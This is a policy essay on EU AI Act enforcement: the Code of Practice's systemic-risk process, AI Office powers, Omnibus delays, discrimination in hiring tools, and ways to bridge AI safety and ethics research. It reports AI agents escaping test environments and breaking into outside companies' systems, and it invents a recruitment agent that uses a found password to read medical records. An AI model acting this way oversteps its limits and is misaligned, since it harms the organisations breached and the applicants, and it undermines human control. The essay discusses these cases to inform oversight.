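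Not everyone in industry supported the compulsory list. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's openly available models, argued in its comment *EU AI Act* that the list would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It said companies should concentrate on more immediate concerns, which is close to what CDT had said about the first draft.

### What the final chapter requires on fundamental rights

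The drafters met their critics part of the way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, keep the four compulsory risks but no longer describe the others as "for potential consideration". Every signatory must now go through three steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic. It must draw on five types of risk, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. The examples include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and the concentration of power.
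2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic, and adds the four compulsory risks.

The full text, also on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, bases the third step's test on the Act's definition, including the condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. So a provider has to consider discrimination, but it need not assess the risk further if it concludes that the risk fails any part of the definition.

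Before release, a provider must send the AI Office a Model Report that describes how it identified the risks, and officials can question its reasoning. The public will usually see less, because signatories publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Several other provisions help a provider or an official who wants to take rights seriously. The possible sources of systemic risk include "discriminatory bias" and the number of people who use a model. Unlike the third draft, the final text also includes capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights. This makes it harder to claim that risks to rights never come from capabilities. The compulsory risk of harmful manipulation also covers exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion.

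The chairs and vice-chairs still favoured the narrower reading. In a statement published with the chapter, they asked the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. They had written the chapter for about five to fifteen providers and feared that the compute threshold would soon cover hundreds of models.

### A hacking model and a biased one

Comparing two hypothetical models shows how important the third step is. One is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The other is the model behind the 300 hiring tools.

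The provider of the hacking model must assess cyber offence. It must write scenarios, such as one in which criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. It must then test the model with state-of-the-art methods and try at least as hard as real attackers would to bring out its abilities. The evaluators need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most tests. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed or the provider can't find anyone qualified.

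The provider also has to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. In one example from the third draft, the risk was unacceptable if a model could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state, at no more than the cost of human experts. The provider must leave a safety margin. If the risk is still unacceptable, the provider can't go ahead until it has fixed the problem, for instance by giving access only to vetted users, and assessed the model again.

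The provider of the biased model first puts discrimination on its provisional list, then asks whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It can answer that older and weaker software also discriminates against women, and cross the risk off. The Code then doesn't require the provider to develop a scenario for the risk, test for it or limit how biased the model may be. Outside evaluators won't catch the omission, because under the Code they test for the systemic risks the provider has identified.

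This is somewhat circular, because the best evidence that a model's capabilities make it more biased would come from testing the model, but the Code requires those tests only for risks the provider has already identified as systemic. However, the provider must first consider published research and known incidents. If a study had found the same bias in a similar model, ignoring it would be hard to justify to the AI Office.

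A provider could also decide to keep discrimination on the list, reasoning that 300 firms chose the model because it is so capable. It would then have to follow nearly the same procedure as for cyber offence. For risks outside the compulsory four, the Code lets providers use other criteria if capability levels don't suit the risk. The provider could therefore run the paired-CV test and withhold the model until the gap between men and women was below, say, one percentage point. The Code sets no limit on the gap, so a private company would be deciding the kind of political question that EDRi and its partners had wanted to leave to legislators.

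| Step | Model that aids cyberattacks | Model that disadvantages women |
|---|---|---|
| Put the risk on the list | Always | Provider must consider it |
| Keep it on the list | Always | Only if the provider finds it specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Scenarios and tests | Required | Required only if the provider keeps it |
| Limit on acceptable risk | Measurable levels of capability | Levels or other criteria, if the provider keeps it |
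| Release | Only if the risk is acceptable | Same condition, if the provider keeps it |
| Report of a serious incident | Within five days, or two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | Within 15 days if it breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights |

The last row applies to both models, whatever the provider decided earlier. If an employer breaks EU equality law because of the model, the provider must report it. But the deadline runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. A hospital notices when its computers stop working, but a woman who doesn't get an interview seldom knows why, and the supermarket and the software firm may not have enough applicants to see the pattern. The provider that didn't test for bias before release is therefore unlikely to hear about it afterwards.

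There is a case for stricter rules for the hacking model. A cyberattack can spread in hours, a handful of people can launch it, and some of the damage may be permanent. The Code lists speed, irreversibility and harm out of proportion to the number of people causing it as features that tend to make a risk systemic. A developer can correct a biased model later, although the correction won't restore the interviews that 9,000 women lost. These differences don't explain why the provider of the biased model may skip a cheap test.

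### Who signed, and what their frameworks cover

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, while xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, 2025). xAI therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, and signing the Code does not conclusively prove that the other companies comply with it.

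Each signatory to the chapter must adopt a safety framework that explains how it decides which risks are acceptable. The joint letter's finding that nearly all such frameworks neglected rights dates from before the final Code, but two later versions from 2025 show the same priorities. OpenAI's April framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September, two months after the Code had made assessing that risk compulsory. Neither company included discrimination among the categories that can delay a release.

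OpenAI and Anthropic do test for bias, and both have published results in the reports that accompany new models. But companies have promised in advance to act if they find a dangerous level of hacking ability, and they have made no such promise about bad results on bias tests. Outsiders also can't tell from a framework whether a signatory considered including discrimination and decided against it. That reasoning belongs in the Model Report, which the AI Office receives in full.

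## What the EU can enforce, and against which harms

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duties it is based on have been binding on developers since August 2025. For the first year, officials could not enforce those duties and relied on what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". On 2 August 2026, officials gained the power to compel answers and impose fines.

### Powers over the developers of models

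The AI Office can start by asking a developer for documents and information. If the answers don't show whether the developer is complying, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, they can demand access to the model and evaluate it. They can then order the developer to meet its duties, and they can order it to reduce a risk only if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The most severe measure is to restrict the model's sale in the EU or recall it.

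The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

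Outside experts can prompt an investigation. The Commission's Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists can vote by simple majority to send it an alert about a model. An alert lets the Commission use its powers and can lead it to move the model to the upper tier, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* on FLI's AI Act website. The panel's members nominated two people from the catastrophic-risk community to lead it: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as chair, and Nicolas Moes of The Future Society as vice-chair.

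The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission wants 38 more, if the 2027 budget allows. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, told Soares that an office this small should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Touzet expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

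In Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT urged the Commission not to spend its resources "solely on" hacking and loss of control. The two positions are compatible in principle, since officials could examine a handful of companies for every kind of risk, but each extra risk takes time from the same few dozen people.

### The first test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing.

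The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, more than 30 in all according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later named three topics: security, evaluation by outsiders, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

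OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the incidents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing a Euronews story of 14 October, that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four months into enforcement, it had not announced a formal case against either company, and opening one would not mean that it had found a breach.

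The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers the two incidents, which both happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers think the Commission cannot act on the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

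The Act's wording gives some support to both sides on whether its duties apply before a model is released. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add very little if the article covered nothing before release. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission while they are still developing them, so at least one duty starts before release. But the duties apply to a "provider", and a company normally becomes one by putting a model on the market.

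Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents reached real companies, but an agent that gets out of a simulated environment by accident doesn't obviously fit that definition.

If a model was already on sale when the test took place, an exemption for work before release should be little help to the company. If it wasn't, the company must still assess the model's systemic risks before releasing it, and could hardly leave out a break-in that the model had already carried out. On this reading, the exemption mostly delays scrutiny. The serious gap is for models that a company uses only for research and never releases, because they could cause the same damage without the company ever having to assess their risks.

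Two further uncertainties could limit the case. The Commission has asked whether the agents entered any organisation based in the EU, which matters because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but he warns that companies may not have to report future incidents.

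### What the Omnibus changed

The AI Office gained its powers six days after the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Omnibus's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets the new dates in an amended Article 113 and makes many other changes.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and border control | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
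| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Any provider or deployer, under strict conditions |
| Sexual images made without consent; child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
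| AI in machinery | The Act's own high-risk requirements | Equivalent requirements in machinery law |

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules for hiring tools by sixteen months, but its effect can last longer because Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly. One sale is enough to qualify, so a firm that sells the first copy of a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption was in the original Act, but the Omnibus moved the cut-off, so every tool launched in the extra sixteen months can also benefit. Tools built on language models may lose the exemption sooner, because firms often replace the underlying model and a regulator could well call that a significant change. Public authorities have until August 2030 to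 make older systems comply.

The rules that the EU postponed include the Act's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, which is narrower than what EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and their partners demanded in 2021. Once the duty applies, deployers may reuse parts of their data protection assessment. A provider that decides its hiring tool is not high-risk must still register it in the EU database, but with less information than before.

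The Omnibus also contains provisions that rights groups can use. Its ban on sexual images covers apps designed to "undress" people, as well as any other system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images if the provider has not taken adequate precautions. This puts responsibility on the company that can prevent the harm, which is what the ten non-profits had wanted for general-purpose AI in 2022. The new rule on sensitive data lets the developer of a language model use information on people's ethnicity or health to test for bias where strictly necessary, but does not require the developer to run the test.

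The AI Office has also gained wider powers over finished products when the same company makes both the product and its underlying model. It can inspect the company's offices, make its promises legally binding, and charge daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. If a model developer sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office could eventually investigate both the tool and the model behind it.

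The rules for model developers that FLI had campaigned for since 2022 stayed on schedule, as the law firm WSGR notes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### One rejected applicant

A woman applies for a job at a supermarket in November 2026. Its CV-sorting tool gives her 42 points out of 100, largely because she spent three years at home with a child. The supermarket interviews only applicants who score at least 60, and nobody reads her CV. Men with the same qualifications get interviews. The rejection she receives doesn't mention the software.

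Data protection law helps her most at the start. She can ask the supermarket for her data and for meaningful information about how the tool reached its score, and the supermarket normally has a month to answer. Since the supermarket rejects everyone who scores below 60, the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the score is itself an automated decision. Such a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. If the exception is that she consented or that the decision is necessary for a contract, she can demand that a person review her case. She can also complain to the data protection authority, or sue for compensation if she can show damage. Her position is weaker if a recruiter reads every CV and often overrules the tool, because the decision is then not solely automated. She also can't find out from her own data how the tool scored the men.

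Under equality law, marking people down for time spent on childcare is indirect discrimination because it puts women at a disadvantage, unless the supermarket can justify it. The applicant doesn't have to prove intent. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the supermarket must disprove it. Those facts are hard to get. In *Meister*, a German case of 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer. She may also run out of time, because German law has long given applicants two months from the rejection to make a claim, while an employer can take up to three months to answer a complicated data request. If she wins, she can expect compensation but probably not the job.

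The AI Act gives her the least help. Anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach, but the supermarket must have broken a rule that already applies. The ban on using software to read applicants' emotions in video interviews has applied since February 2025, and the transparency rules for chatbots that pass for a person started in August, but neither covers the screening of her CV.

Article 86 of the Act also provides a right to an explanation, which the Omnibus did not formally postpone. But that right applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies hiring software as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. Article 111(2) is another obstacle, because the tool was on the market before then. A court might find a way around both provisions, but her lawyer would be unwise to count on it.

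| Law | What she can use now | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Access to her data, an explanation, human review, a complaint, compensation | No figures on other applicants; weaker if a person really decides |
| Equality law | Compensation, with a shifted burden of proof | Finding the first evidence in time |
| AI Act: bans and transparency | A complaint to a national authority | Ordinary CV sorting breaks neither set of rules |
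| AI Act: high-risk rules | Probably nothing | Not applicable until December 2027, and perhaps not to this tool even then |

The applicant also has no obvious way to complain about the company behind the language model. The AI Office's complaint form is for AI systems under its supervision, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Firms that build on a developer's model have a separate channel for complaints about that developer. The software firm could use it, but the applicant would first have to persuade the firm that its own product was at fault.

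If the tool came on the market in September 2026, the Omnibus deprived her of substantial protections. Under the old timetable, the software firm would have had to look for bias in its data, and the supermarket would have had to arrange human oversight and tell her that it used the tool. If the tool was already on sale in 2025, the original Act would probably have exempted it too. The Act gives individuals no right to compensation, so she would not have received any under it in either case.

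An equality body could act for her or investigate on its own initiative. The amended Article 77 lets it obtain documents about an AI system through the national market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. These documents could eventually supply the error rates that a single claimant can't calculate. But Article 77 covers documents that companies keep under the Act, and the software firm has few of these to hand over until the high-risk duties apply. For now, the equality body has to rely on its powers under other laws.

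### Why the rules for models came first

The EU's own explanation is that nobody was ready. The Omnibus cites late standards, missing guidance, national authorities that were slow to be set up, and higher compliance costs than expected. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes the same problems. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still drafts in July 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, although the Act required them by February.

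This explains much of the difference. Model developers already had a Code to follow, and they answer to one office in Brussels. The software firm needs standards that European standards bodies haven't finished, and 27 countries have to appoint and staff the authorities that will check it. But a supermarket doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant that software ranked her, or to explain afterwards what part the score played. Legislators postponed both kinds of duty, though they could have postponed only the technical ones.

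Industry pressure helps to explain that choice, though the evidence is circumstantial. The recitals emphasise compliance costs, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators held up the final deal over AI in regulated products. Machinery then moved to its own law, which suits manufacturers. Pressure explains the order less well, because technology companies had fought the rules for models just as hard and did not get them postponed. The American government is also hostile, and President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law. Even so, the first developers to face possible proceedings are American.

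The framing divide did not set the original timetable. Under the 2024 Act, the high-risk rules for hiring and the AI Office's powers over models would have started on the same day, and the bans, which rights groups cared about most, applied eighteen months earlier. Legislators had still not lost interest in wrongs to individuals when they passed the Omnibus, since it added a ban that protects identifiable victims and made it apply within five months.

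Officials' choices since August show the divide more clearly. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on loss of control, the monitoring of models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Virkkunen's account of the first requests listed three topics, of which only the monitoring of use is clearly connected to discrimination. The summer's incidents justify these priorities. But those incidents became known because two companies reported them, and a company is unlikely to report that its model has been lowering women's scores.

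The Commission lists threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that developers must address. The Code's list of four compulsory risks doesn't prevent officials from asking about others. The AI Office could ask any signatory whose Model Report leaves out discrimination to explain why, and it wouldn't have to wait for a standard or for December 2027 to do so.

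## Rules that could serve both concerns

An AI Office that questioned developers about discrimination as well as hacking would need people who can test for both. Such people are rare because researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly work with others in their own field. Two studies have tried to measure how separate the two fields are.

### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were within one field, counting each pair of researchers who have written together as one collaboration. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that pairing the same researchers at random would give about 51%, so chance alone doesn't explain the separation.

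The published percentages are consistent if each researcher is counted in only one of the two fields. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the many researchers who had used both vocabularies or assigned each of them to one field.

Roytburg and Miller claim that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the links between the fields. But the results behind this claim concern authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so a few prolific people connect this network whatever they study. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs of researchers can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled.

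Researchers can also learn from people they never write with, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how papers in each field treat the other field. They collected 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it addresses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it combines the two fields' concerns). Scores of 3 and 4 count as high.

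| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What the authors do | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Ignore the other field or cite it in passing | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Put both sets of concerns side by side and avoid the disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Address the disagreements and look for work that serves both fields | 59 |
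| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Reject the other field's view of the problem | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, but this is not a sign of hostility, since someone who measures errors in face recognition has no particular reason to discuss loss of control. The counts for the three small groups are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with the model was modest until they read its explanations and changed some of their own scores. Only 100 of those papers were randomly sampled from the disengaged group. If just 2% of that group was misclassified, that would be 67 papers, more than the model classified as critical bridging.

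Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, how to spot benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to, and how to prevent malicious use, but their researchers often want different things from the answers. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected applicant can act on, while a safety researcher wants to know what is happening inside the model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend working on such problems together without trying to merge the communities or their philosophies.

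Public oversight, including audits and incident reports, comes up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that attempt critical bridging but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that do. This is odd, because rights groups have long campaigned for oversight. It may be partly because ethics researchers raise the subject when criticising the safety field, since it appears in seven of their 26 confrontational papers.

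Differing views about evidence also discourage collaboration. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers and found that those with technical backgrounds tended to place less value on studies of human subjects and to collaborate less across disciplines. Most participants came through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the difference may well be larger elsewhere.

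### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh had earlier proposed a theory connecting the two kinds of harm in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Most writers on existential risk imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock they could once have survived destroys them.

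Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't organise a response because nobody believes them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

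A calculation with invented numbers shows why the earlier harms matter. Suppose a shock of this size has a 5% chance of happening in any year. A society with sound institutions fails to recover from 1% of such shocks, and one with damaged institutions from 10%. The chance of collapse within 50 years is about 2.5% with sound institutions and 22% with damaged ones. In this example, the propaganda and surveillance made collapse about nine times as likely, even though they didn't cause the power cut. Nobody knows the real figures, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate them.

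One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites the speed at which COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but not that the world can't recover from it. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor them. That is fair, but monitoring might not reveal the point of no return in time.

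Someone worried mainly about catastrophe could also point out that the collapse in the scenario depends on a huge cyberattack. Preventing the attack might be easier than repairing public debate.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp describe a path from rights violations to collapse that resembles Kasirzadeh's, but theirs is a single chain, so breaking any link stops it. The harms Kasirzadeh describes reinforce one another, and collapse can follow even if one of them is absent. This makes collapse harder to prevent, but it also makes the accumulative theory harder to disprove, since almost any harm might weaken society a little.

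The accumulative theory has a drawback for rights groups. It gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about discrimination, but only because of what discrimination might lead to. If researchers showed that biased hiring software had no effect on democracy, the theory would give no reason to act against it, even though rejected applicants would have the same complaint as before.

### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

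Others have attacked the habit of sorting AI harms into near-term and long-term ones. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the EU's Scientific Panel has nominated as its chair, argued with Stephen Cave in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it is a mistake to see the two as disconnected. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the labels mix up four separate questions:

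- How advanced is the AI system?
- How far in the future are its effects?
- How certain are they?
- How extreme are they?

The answers need not go together. A simple scoring program is old technology, but it can entrench inequality for generations. The danger that a model will help someone make a biological weapon is uncertain and extreme, but that model could already be on sale. Prunkl and Whittlestone also separate disagreements about facts, such as how fast AI will improve, from disagreements about values, such as whether to help the worst-off first. New test results could settle only the factual disagreements.

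In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) propose that both camps use a risk matrix, a chart that companies use to rank dangers by likelihood and impact. Their example is a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the end of its carbon-intensive business. Its managers accept that both problems are real, match the effort to each risk, and check that the two plans are compatible.

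The weakness of the matrix is that someone has to judge each risk's likelihood and impact. Sætra and Danaher tentatively place extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at very high likelihood and lower impact. An AlgorithmWatch researcher might accept the likelihoods but object to measuring rights violations and deaths on the same scale, a problem Sætra and Danaher recognise. Some critics regard the choice of which risks to discuss as political, and would probably refuse to negotiate a shared matrix.

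*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. The ten organisations that wrote to Parliament in October 2022 did much the same. A good test of such a policy is whether each community would still want it if the other's fears proved groundless.

### Independent assessment

Outside testing would clearly serve both concerns. People worried about catastrophe want outsiders to check a developer's claims before release, and people worried about discrimination want them to run the test with paired CVs. But the Code of Practice confines outside evaluators to the developer's own list of systemic risks, a problem that *Civil society's urgent warning* had identified in the third draft. Letting evaluators add other risks to the list would fix this.

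Testing for both at once also makes technical sense, because a safeguard against one harm can cause another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic speech made language models more biased against marginalised groups. A filter against biological weapons could similarly refuse innocent questions more often when people write in a dialect or a second language. An evaluator who tests only for weapons would miss this problem.

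Harmful manipulation would be a natural place to begin, because it is already on the Code's compulsory list. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that this risk overlaps with those the largest platforms must assess under the Digital Services Act, which also requires independent audits.

The two communities would still disagree about who should decide what counts as a pass. Rights groups want legislators to decide, while safety evaluators are more used to developers setting their own limits, which is quicker.

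### Incident reports

After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). Under a good reporting system, officials would have known before the public did, and the same system could also cover discrimination.

Under the present rules, developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems will mostly report to national authorities once the rules for those systems apply. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a separate Commission template for each. Nobody is required to combine or publish the reports, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most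 people would call serious.

The deadlines also have a gap, because the Act requires model developers to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). The Code sets specific deadlines, but only for companies that signed it, and Meta did not. Under the AI Omnibus, some providers of AI systems will now report directly to the AI Office, which is an improvement because one office could see both kinds of report from those companies.

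The table sketches a report on an invented incident in 2028, after the high-risk rules have started to apply. The hiring agent in the incident runs on a model that many other hiring tools use. Most of the fields come from the Code's requirements, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarises. The comparison by sex, the count of other products and the decision about publication are additions.

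| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | 3 to 21 February 2028 |
| Chain of events | A recruitment agent found a password in a shared folder. It opened sick-leave records at another company and lowered the scores of applicants with long absences, many of them for pregnancy |
| People harmed | 4,000 applicants whose records it opened, some of whom lost an interview as a result |
| Dangerous capability | It found and used a password outside the systems it had permission to enter, and nobody had told it to |
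| Comparison by sex | It recommended 600 of 2,000 men (30%) and 480 of 2,000 equally qualified women (24%) |
| Root cause | The instruction to find "reliable" staff, combined with access to too many files |
| Other products at risk | 300 hiring tools use the model, and 40 of them give it similar access |
| Response | The software firm has removed the access, and people are reassessing the applications |
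| Request to the AI Office | Warn the other 40 firms and inform the equality bodies |
| Publication | Publish the employer, the dates and the figures now; withhold how the agent found the password until the other firms have fixed the problem |

A security specialist given only this report's account of the break-in would change the password and leave the women's scores as they were. An equality body given only the comparison of scores by sex would see a gap between men and women but not know that the agent had read their medical absences. Under the Code's deadlines, the developer could send the account of the break-in within five days and add the comparison ten days later.

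Both communities would also gain from reports of near misses, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes among its criteria for rating incident reporting. An agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails is a near miss. So is a bias test that finds a 10-point gap in a hiring tool before any employer has bought it. The two communities would probably disagree about the threshold for reporting. A single attempted escape may deserve a report, but one woman's rejection can't show bias until someone has compared thousands of applications. A rule that required reports only after dramatic events would therefore favour the catastrophic-risk community.

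### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees often know what outsiders would need months to discover. They may have seen a model behave dangerously in a test that the company never mentioned, or seen the results of a bias test that managers decided to ignore. According to 高, the AI Office now has a confidential tool that people who work with AI providers can use to report suspected breaches. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower law, which forbids retaliation, to people who report breaches of the AI Act's rules.

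Neither employee could be confident of protection that depends on reporting a "breach". A developer may be allowed to drop discrimination from its list of systemic risks, in which case ignoring the bias test might not break the Act. The company might use the dangerous model only for research, which the Act may not cover. A rule that protected anyone who reports a serious risk in good faith, whether or not anyone has broken the law, would help both employees equally.

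Whistleblowers who go to the press are a harder case. A rights group would normally welcome the publication of internal bias figures, but if documents explain how a model helped someone design a virus, a safety researcher would want them to stay with a regulator, even a slow one.

### Documentation for the firms downstream

A firm that builds on a model needs to know how the model fails. In the invented incident, the developer might have noticed in testing that its model looks for passwords when it can't open a file. A single document giving the software firm this finding and the results of a bias test could have prevented both harms, because the firm could have restricted the agent's access and would have known to compare scores for men and women from the first week.

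Under the current rules, the firm may get neither warning. *Civil society's urgent warning* raised the concern that developers would refuse to share information on any risk they had not selected for assessment. A simple remedy would be to make developers pass on every significant failure they have found, including those they don't consider systemic.

The limits of disclosure matter more to rights groups, because a business customer can restrict an agent's access in an afternoon but can't retrain a biased model. Safety researchers worry that a detailed list of a model's weaknesses would also help attackers, and a popular model may have thousands of business customers who would receive it.

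### Rights impact assessments

Rights groups want this rule more than any other, and it is the one the catastrophic-risk community has asked for least. AlgorithmWatch is developing tools for such assessments. The tools compare risks systematically, include the limits of the comparison, and draw on the views of different groups of people.

The catastrophic-risk community would gain a record of where powerful models are in use, which it currently lacks. An assessment could cover which systems an AI agent can change, who can stop it, and whether staff could still do the work without it. A hospital would need this information to protect its patients, and safety researchers would want it from every hospital.

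Kasirzadeh's theory makes such records even more valuable. Kasirzadeh proposes managing accumulative risk through a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, alongside central control of the most advanced AI. The EU already has the outline of this system in its national authorities and the AI Office, but it lacks the data. If 200 benefits offices published their assessments, someone could notice that 150 of the offices depended on the same model, a weakness that no single office could see.

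The two communities would disagree about how much to publish. A public list of benefits offices and the models they use helps claimants, but safety researchers would want some entries to be confidential because the same list for power stations would help attackers. Rights groups have reason to be wary of that exception, since police forces and border agencies would be quick to claim it.

### Conflicts that shared rules leave open

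Suppose a developer calculates that refusing biology questions from people of three nationalities would cut the chance of a pandemic that kills all 8 billion people by one in a hundred million. The filter would save 80 lives in expectation and inconvenience thousands of honest students. Anyone who decides by expected harm alone should accept it. A rights lawyer would see the same discrimination by nationality as in the Dutch tax authorities' citizenship question.

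EU law allows limits on most rights, but only if they are necessary and proportionate. A court would ask whether the developer could check users' professional credentials instead, and often an alternative like this will exist. When none does, the two ways of deciding lead to different decisions, and audits and reporting forms can't resolve the conflict.

The burden of proof is just as hard to share. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 150 of 500 men and 135 of 500 equally qualified women. The gap is three percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points. If the women must prove that the tool disadvantages them, they will probably lose, because chance could explain the difference. If the company must prove that the gap is smaller than five points, it will lose on the same figures.

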